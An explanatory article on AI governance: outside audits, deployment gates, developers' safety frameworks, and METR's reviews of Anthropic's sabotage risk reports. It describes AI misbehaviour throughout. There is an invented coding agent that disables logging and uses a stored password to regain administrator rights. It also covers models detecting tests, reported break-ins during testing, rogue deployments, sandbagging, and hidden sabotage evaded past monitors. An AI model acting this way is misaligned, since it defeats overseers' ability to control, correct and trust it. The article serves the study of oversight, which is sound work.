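# Audits, deployment gates and legal requirements in AI alignment practice

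## What audits, deployment gates and legal duties add to alignment work

AI alignment is research that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Researchers develop training methods, look for harmful behavior in finished models, and study how those models work internally. Much of this work is done by the companies that build frontier models (those at or near the highest capability at the time). These companies also decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release.

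Audits, deployment gates and legal duties all affect that decision. An audit lets an outsider examine the developer's evidence. A deployment gate makes the decision depend on conditions stated in advance. Legal duties make some of these steps compulsory, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to impose them. These measures don't align a model, but they can make it harder for a developer to be wrong about its model without anyone noticing, or to go ahead despite a known problem.

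### Why a developer's own tests do not settle the matter

When a developer tests its own model, its staff pick the tasks, decide how hard to push the model to show what it can do, and set the score that counts as dangerous. Outsiders usually see only the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, points out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

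The developer also holds the evidence. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave this as one reason for creating the institute, a state testing body. According to the paper, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results.

The developer also gains from release. A company that competes on capability and speed must also judge whether its own product is too risky to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites older cases from the technology industry. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team after blocking their critiques of large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about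 bias and misinformation.

Even when acting in good faith, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, and the people who built a system may be poor at imagining how it will fail when others use it. Yet they know far more about it than anyone else. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) noted that outside auditors could typically query a system and read its outputs, while employees could also examine training data and intermediate versions. Much of the institutional design in this field is an attempt to combine employees' access with outsiders' independence.

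An independent assessor can still run a poor test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure remain very hard to build, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. A further difficulty in testing alignment is that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which announced a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An outside auditor who runs the same kind of test as the developer will have the same problem.

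### The basic terms

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to test its Claude models on tasks that a program would need to master to gather resources and survive on its own. It would count success on half of them as an early sign of the ability to self-replicate.

*Verification* is narrower because it confirms or refutes one specific claim. For example, if a company states how much computing power it used to train a model, a verifier can check that figure against the company's records.

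An *audit* is an outside party's check of a developer's claims, systems and practices, using non-public information, and it may include both evaluation and verification. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, carried out a small audit of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's staff read additional unpublished material from Anthropic and concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. Their finding was about Anthropic's argument, so the risk itself may still have been low. Audits differ a good deal in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading them.

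Other writers use "audit" more loosely. Raji and colleagues distinguish first-party audits, in which a company checks its own product; second-party audits, done by a customer or other contractual partner, or by someone that partner hires; and third-party audits, done by an ostensibly independent body. Only third-party work with inside access counts as an audit in the sense used here.

A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. In its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and promised stricter security and safeguards at each higher level.

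A *deployment gate* bars a developer from training a model further, using it internally or releasing it until stated conditions are met. The same policy included one. Anthropic committed not to deploy a model at the third level until thorough red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out harmful behaviour, had found no risk of catastrophe.

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before release. For example, engineers deploy an unreleased model internally when they let it write and run code on the company's servers.

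### From a claim to a correction

These pieces form a loop. The developer makes a safety claim about a model and gathers evidence for it from evaluations, training records and usage logs. An outsider checks whether the evidence is sound and supports the claim. Someone with authority then decides whether the model passes the gate, perhaps with restrictions. Once the model is in use, people or software monitor it, and when they detect something the claim ruled out, the developer has to correct the model or the claim. A corrected model needs a new claim, which goes through the same steps.

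Suppose a company wants its engineers to use Heron, a coding agent it has built, on internal servers. The company claims that Heron will not switch off the software that monitors it, even when the monitoring gets in the way of a task. Its evidence is 2,000 simulated tasks in which Heron never did so. An outside auditor, who has permission to read Heron's written reasoning, notices that it often remarked that a task looked like a test. The auditor builds 500 new tasks from real engineering work, and in six of them Heron disables a logging tool to finish sooner. The company's safety committee approves Heron for use, but without administrator rights and with a person reviewing any session that the monitoring software flags. Two months later, in a flagged session, Heron uses an engineer's stored password to get those rights back. The company could keep Heron and narrow its claim to machines that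 hold no passwords, but it decides to retrain the agent instead. The old evidence doesn't apply to the new model, and the auditor has to write new tasks because the company used the old ones in the retraining.

The process could have failed at any step. If the claim had been that Heron was "safe", no test result would have clearly contradicted it. If the auditor had reported only to the engineers who built Heron, the committee might never have heard about the six tasks. And unless a law required it, the company could have refused to let the auditor in or to report the password incident to a regulator.

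Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They report that, as of December 2025, outside assessments were still one-off, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving assessors access to check them again.

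### How the practice developed

Outsiders were scrutinizing algorithms before frontier models existed. The Gender Shades audit, for example, found that commercial facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Such studies usually came after a product had affected people. Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, therefore proposed in 2020 that a dedicated team of employees audit a system before launch. Their procedure had five stages (scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection) and measured the product against the company's own ethical principles. They tried it on two invented products, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse, where an error might break up a family or leave a child in danger. The results could inform a decision to abandon the product, which made the audit a kind of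 deployment gate, but the company alone decided whether to launch.

Two years later, Raji and different co-authors compared audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to bring accountability. Much depended on who selected and paid the auditor, what the auditor could see, which standards applied and what became public afterwards. Legislative proposals at the time relied on internal audits that companies would commission, pay for and control.

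Frontier developers took up the subject out of concern about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and committed the company to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its safety procedures fell behind the models' capabilities. A week later, METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR recommended that such a policy state the limits beyond which scaling becomes unsafe, the protections needed, the procedure for evaluation, the response if a model crosses a limit, and how others can hold the developer to these commitments. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. The field was small. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice" on its policy, and METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's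 policy has since changed, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a version 3.1.

Governments began testing models at about the same time. The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, on 2 November 2023. Its founding paper stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would not take responsibility for release decisions. In the United States, the news site MeriTalk reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then conducted more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so that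 testers can see what the models can do.

Nearly all of this work examined a single model in the run-up to its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) described the risks this approach misses. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and employees can misuse it in secret. An agent with unintended goals could sabotage research while it works inside the company, or even while it is still in training. METR considered testing before release probably necessary, but it also asked for earlier tests, better security and monitoring inside the company, and more disclosure. An incident in July 2026 supported its argument. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) recounted that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, which was too early for a gate at release to prevent it.

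METR (2025) had by then announced that it would assess each company "as an entity". It ran the first such assessment in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one highly robust. A pre-release test of a single model could not support this conclusion, which depends on the companies' monitoring as much as on the models. However, any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information.

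METR considers periodic assessment of companies "much more promising" for risks from misalignment than assessment of single models at release. Brundage and colleagues also recommend auditing the whole organisation, because harm can arise from a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Three of the co-authors work at METR, so the two recommendations are not fully independent. The older practice of assessing particular models continues. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two company-level exercises, both from 2026, and 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, the latest from September 2026.

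### Three questions about any control

Disputes over whether audits and gates "work" often run together three different questions.

Whether a company followed a control is a matter of record. An auditor with access to documents and staff can find out whether the company ran the red-teaming it had promised, and whether it did so before or after the release.

A tester can follow a procedure faithfully and still miss what matters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, regularly tested commercial facial recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. As Raji and colleagues recount, it therefore missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The equivalent worry in alignment is that a model may behave well because it has detected the test, in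 which case a complete and honest record of passed evaluations would be worth little.

A true finding does not reduce harm if the developer ignores it or uses it as advertising. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method, but this did not address the legal challenges over how it had collected people's faces. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues report that testers at British and American government institutes found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. This is good evidence of repair, but measuring how much harm it prevented would require knowing what the unrepaired models would have done.

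The effect on harm also depends on companies that never adopted the control. When METR argued for scaling policies in 2023, it raised the possibility that cautious developers might obey accurate warnings and slow down while incautious ones pressed ahead, so total risk could stay the same or rise. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue scaling if it judged the danger from its rivals to be unacceptable, had exhausted other means of preventing it, and told its employees, its board and the state authorities that continuing was no longer safe.

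## Deployment gates: from a test result to a decision

A test result can't be used to decide whether to deploy a model until someone has settled which results count as dangerous, what the company must do if it gets one, and who may approve deployment anyway. A company that hasn't settled any one of these in advance will have to do so when the model is finished and the launch date is approaching.

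### The parts of a gate

Anthropic's rules on biological and chemical weapons, for example, begin with a *threat model*, an account of who might do harm with an AI model and how. One threat model in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known kind of weapon. Another covers well-funded teams that want to develop new kinds.

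The *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious. For the people with basic training, Anthropic sets this threshold at a model that could "significantly help" them, but it has had trouble telling when a model reaches it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the tests its staff could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

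The test needs *full elicitation*, which means drawing out the model's best performance, because an attacker may try harder than a tester. Testers remove refusals where they can, give the model tools and ask in many different ways. Anthropic originally fixed the effort at 1% of compute, but in October 2024 it began asking testers to match the effort they would expect from a real adversary. Not every developer has provisions on elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts seven companies that do, and twelve with provisions on accountability.

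A *safety margin* is the distance a company keeps between the models it has cleared and the threshold. Models can improve after a test, when users find better prompts or the developer adds tools, and the next model may arrive before the next round of testing. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer. The company dropped that number in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Google DeepMind (2025) creates a margin by applying some protections before a model reaches a threshold.

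The *required safeguards* come next. For known weapons, Anthropic's include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), controls on which users may bypass the screening, rewards for people who find ways around it, and security against theft of the model. A model can pass because of safeguards that are later found to have a gap. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

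At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They report it afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The decision needs the board's and trust's approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

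The other two leading developers also rely on insiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the safeguards. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a written safety case before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. So 20 of the 830 models that pass, or about 2.4%, are dangerous.

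Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, then

P(dangerous, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81). The table shows what happens when the tests change.

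| Testing | Dangerous models that pass, of 100 | Safe models that pass, of 900 | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test that catches 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| One test that catches 40% | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
| Two independent tests that each catch 80% | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |
| Two tests that each catch 80% but share 15 blind spots | about 15 | 729 | about 2% |

If the detection rate falls to 40%, a pass lowers the company's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 6.9%. The rate could fall this far without anyone changing the test, for example if models learn to recognise when they are being tested.

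A second test reduces the risk much less if it tends to miss the same dangerous models as the first. If the two tests' misses are independent, the second catches 16 of the 20 dangerous models that got through the first, and the risk drops from 2.4% to about 0.5%. But suppose that 15 of the 20 got through for a reason that applies to both tests, such as a dangerous skill that neither team thought to look for. Each test alone still catches 80 of the 100 dangerous models, but together they catch only about 85, because the second test finds nearly all of the other five and none of the 15. The risk then drops only to about 2%. The company would do better with a second test that works differently, even a weaker one, than with a good copy of the first.

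The same arithmetic explains why people inside a company resist a bad result. The single 80% test flags 170 models, and 90 of them are safe. Anyone who calls a particular alarm false will be right more often than not, even though the flagged group includes most of the dangerous models. It helps to decide on the response before anyone knows which model it will delay.

### Gates on training, internal use and release

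Internal use and release carry different risks. Release exposes a model to many strangers, some of whom will try to misuse it. Internal users are fewer and better known, but the model may be able to access source code, the machines that train its successors and the safety tests.

In OpenAI's framework, when the gate applies depends on how dangerous the model is. A model rated High could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one would open "unprecedented new pathways", as quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*. OpenAI commits to not deploying a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

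The first real case under this rule came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the model as Astra and described the finding and the break-in at Hugging Face as two signs that the company needed stronger controls throughout training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person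 guiding each step.

So OpenAI did hold back training before it was sure. But its framework specified no response to Critical capabilities, as the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in April 2025, and OpenAI was preparing a new version when the case arrived. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published four weeks after the rating, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

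By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for each stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against large-scale misuse after release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These controls limit the damage once something has gone wrong, but developers still need a gate to decide whether a run should start.

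A gate at public release does not cover what a model does before then, and some models are never released. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a "Model 2" intended only for internal use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that this model scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, one of its released models. A rule that applied only to releases would not cover the higher-scoring model. Mowshowitz also pointed to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

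An internal model could also weaken the later gate. Anthropic's policy describes AI systems, heavily used within an AI company, that could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence staff use to judge safety. A release decision would then rest on results that an earlier model had tampered with. Anthropic responds mostly with disclosure, which can come after the model is already in use. It promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has publicly analysed. Its risk reports also cover internal deployments that took place between reports.

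### Three company frameworks compared

All three companies have revised their published frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is the latest of four editions. It uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards, and adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
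|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known and new biological or chemical weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some domains |
| Required action | Keep existing protections against weapons; report on misalignment; carry out set projects once AI automates research | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | Internal approval of a safety case before broad deployment; some protections before a model reaches a threshold |
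| Allowance for rivals | Treats its most demanding measures as advice to the whole industry; promises delay only in certain competitive situations | Would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one | Acknowledges that its security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |

Which abilities a company sets thresholds for matters as much as how high it sets them. Astra's hacking ability put it in OpenAI's most serious category, but Anthropic has no separate threshold for that ability and does not count cyberattack among its core threat models. Mowshowitz understands the argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough, but finds the omission odd. Anthropic's scaling policy would not oblige it to take precautions over a model with Astra's skills, though it may still do so, and it says that it addresses other concerns outside the policy.

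OpenAI introduced its allowance for rivals in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Withholding a capability that everyone can already buy protects few people, but the exception also lets the least careful developer decide when the others may relax their safeguards. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's new capability levels and stricter security standard, but calls its governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgment.

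### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a gate in the strict sense. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had put the next level of safeguards in place and confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. If scaling got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic would have to pause. It dropped that unilateral commitment in version 3.0.

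Anthropic gave several reasons. Thresholds had proved ambiguous in practice, so crossing one did not produce the public evidence that might have persuaded governments and other companies. The US government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth. And no single company could provide the safeguards that later levels might require. According to a RAND report Anthropic cited, the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible" to meet and would probably require help from the national security community.

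These rested on an argument about competition that METR had raised in 2023, that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones pressed ahead. Anthropic added in the new policy that a developer that stopped alone would also lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Many outsiders saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, objected that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. They doubted that a company would have the same effect if it published a report admitting high risk but deployed the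 model anyway. They also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse. They thought Anthropic could have added some unilateral commitments that demanded little of it, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval for models above a certain capability.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to a more favourable view. The old pledge had always contained an escape clause, at first for an "extreme emergency" and later for whenever a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. A pledge that imposes ruinous costs at a threshold also gives the company a reason to deny reaching it. They preferred an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company would not keep, and they noted that existing safeguards stayed in place.

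Ambiguity is the least convincing of Anthropic's reasons for dropping a pause. A company can decide to act whenever it can't rule out danger, as Anthropic did when it introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 and as OpenAI did with Astra. The argument about competition is harder to answer, but it rests on a prediction, and Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI's pause six months later shows that a leading developer can stop some of its most advanced work alone, at least for a time. But OpenAI says in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it now wants common thresholds that every developer must clear.

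Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then hold back development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make such arguments and it can't yet match their overall protection. It concedes that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether either situation applies. In April 2026 it added that it might consider pausing in other circumstances. Two months later it backed a general pause, but only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

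### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

A hard case soon arose under the new arrangement. Anthropic has a threshold for automated research because AI that speeds up AI development could bring on every other danger, perhaps before anyone could prepare safeguards.

Anthropic has defined this threshold in several ways. Before February 2026, the next level was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 set a much higher bar, requiring a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic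 acceleration" of AI progress.

For the acceleration route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. This means double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

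Doubling the pace of progress is hard because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Fitting two such years into one would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which doubling the researchers' output would not necessarily achieve. And if AI only made up for the loss of other sources of progress, the pace would stay the same and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic added that clarification in July, saying the threshold had been difficult to put into practice.

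Such revisions worry Mowshowitz. He expects developers to reword a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act when a model seems dangerous without technically crossing one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he objects that people in a hurry to launch will find reasons to disregard a threshold, which a commitment made in advance is supposed to prevent.

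The determination came in a securities filing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 2 November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with some uncertainty, not to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the company's trajectory.

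Deciding on expectation lets a company act earlier. Benchmarks lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waits for proof of acceleration may act after the dangerous period has begun. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. But deciding on expectation also gives outsiders less to check. Zinner observes that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

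The determination did not stop anything. At this threshold Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and to attack its own safeguards more effectively than participants in its bug bounty programmes do. Its risk reports must cover this work, and at least one outside expert must review them. None of these plans bars Anthropic from training, using or releasing a model while the work is unfinished, and the policy sets no waiting period like those some people have proposed for law. The policy does list demands that would amount to a gate, including strong arguments that thieves, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe,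 but it presents them as recommendations for the whole industry.

It is also unclear how far the stricter rules on outside review now apply. Anthropic must commission a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. The company has now declared that the threshold has been met, but it has not said that any existing model crosses it. In the same filing, it told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

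## Risk reports and what outside reviewers found in them

Whoever approves a model at a deployment gate relies on an argument that the risk is low enough. Anthropic publishes these arguments in risk reports, and METR published five reviews of them between October 2025 and November 2026. METR often found Anthropic's conclusions more convincing than the reasons it gave for them.

### The parts of a safety case

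A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular system and use. Suppose the company that built Heron, the imaginary coding agent, claims it can safely let Heron work on its internal servers for six months. No single test could establish this, so the company divides the claim into sub-claims: Heron seldom tries to disable its monitoring, it lacks the permissions to succeed, and staff would notice within an hour if it did. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test results, a list of permissions, or a drill in which an employee plays a misbehaving agent. The case also depends on assumptions, for instance that no machine Heron can reach stores an engineer's password.

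A *defeater* is a fact that would undermine the case. If Heron finds a stored password, the sub-claim about permissions is false. If Heron recognised the simulated tasks as tests, the sub-claim about its behaviour may still be true, but the results are now only weak evidence for it. A careful developer lists the defeaters it can think of and gives evidence against each, so readers can see which discoveries would change the conclusion.

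Anthropic's scaling policy once required a document of this kind, called an "affirmative case", for models past its threshold for automated research. Anthropic published a trial run in October 2025, before any model had crossed that threshold. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained that they called it a risk report because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that Anthropic had reached a level of risk fixed in advance. A reader could therefore accept everything in a risk report and still think the company should not have released the model.

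### The argument about Claude Opus 4

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when drafting began, might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It meant harmful actions that the model takes of its own accord, so it left out misuse by people. The analysis took six months and required information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The team examined nine routes to harm, including poisoning the training data of later models, escaping from the company's control, and sabotaging decisions inside a major government. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

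1. Many routes to catastrophe would require Opus 4 to carry out a long, complex plan without anyone noticing.
2. Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes.
3. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
4. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.
5. Monitoring and security, though incomplete, further limit what it could do.
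6. So the risk of sabotage that contributes significantly to a catastrophe is very low, but not negligible.

To support the second premise, Anthropic pointed to clear errors on long software tasks and to more basic failures, such as sometimes getting two-digit arithmetic wrong and trying to receive payments at account numbers Opus 4 had made up. These errors could instead be *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but Anthropic thought this very unlikely. It had trained the model hard for reliability, and a model that seemed unreliable would get less access and so fewer chances to do harm. Earlier models had also been unreliable, so to be sandbagging, Opus 4 would have had to become both competent and deceptive in one step.

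The third premise relied partly on tests of sabotage. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an innocent task while secretly completing a harmful one. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not keep from mentioning the harmful task. In another test, it had to do machine learning research badly on purpose without a weaker monitoring model catching it. It generally either sabotaged the work too obviously or did the work adequately. Anthropic warned that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's full ability in these tests.

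Evidence for the fourth premise came from an alignment audit, monitoring, and trials in which auditors looked for flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into models. This evidence depends on the third premise, because a model that could recognise a test and hide its goals might pass. The third premise depends in turn on the second, since a model that fails at complex tasks would probably also fail visibly at some of its sabotage. Anthropic acknowledged that the risk might rise substantially if any of the main supports for its argument became much weaker.

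The argument was less reassuring about harm a model could do in a single action. Of the nine routes, Anthropic was least able to rule out a deliberate leak of its own secrets, which it also considered the furthest removed from catastrophe.

### METR's first two reviews

METR read the unredacted pilot report, an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and sample data from earlier tests. Anthropic could check METR's text for confidential information before publication, but changed nothing. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low and judged the redactions small and justified. As Anthropic revised its report, the number of issues in METR's review fell from 23 to 12.

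METR only "mostly" agreed with the third and fourth premises. It thought Opus 4 could act on a bad goal without putting the goal into words. For example, if trainers penalise a model for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing down the intention. It might also learn to detect that it is being tested without reasoning about it. The trials with deliberately flawed models did little to reassure METR, because the flaws were broad and easy to trigger, and auditors who found them might still miss a subtle one. METR accepted the conclusion largely because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

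METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that no one had trained the model to conceal an ability and that the model's written reasoning was not misleadingly innocent. Anthropic at first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to compare their accounts with those answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

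In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put more weight on the model's goals. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such tests. It added that the model's limited abilities, together with security and monitoring, would make ambitious sabotage very difficult.

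METR again read the unredacted text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. This time Anthropic could veto publication but did not, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, the reviewers agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But they were uncertain whether Opus 4.6 would be unable to hide misaligned goals, because Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how often the model recognised them as artificial or how this affected its behaviour.

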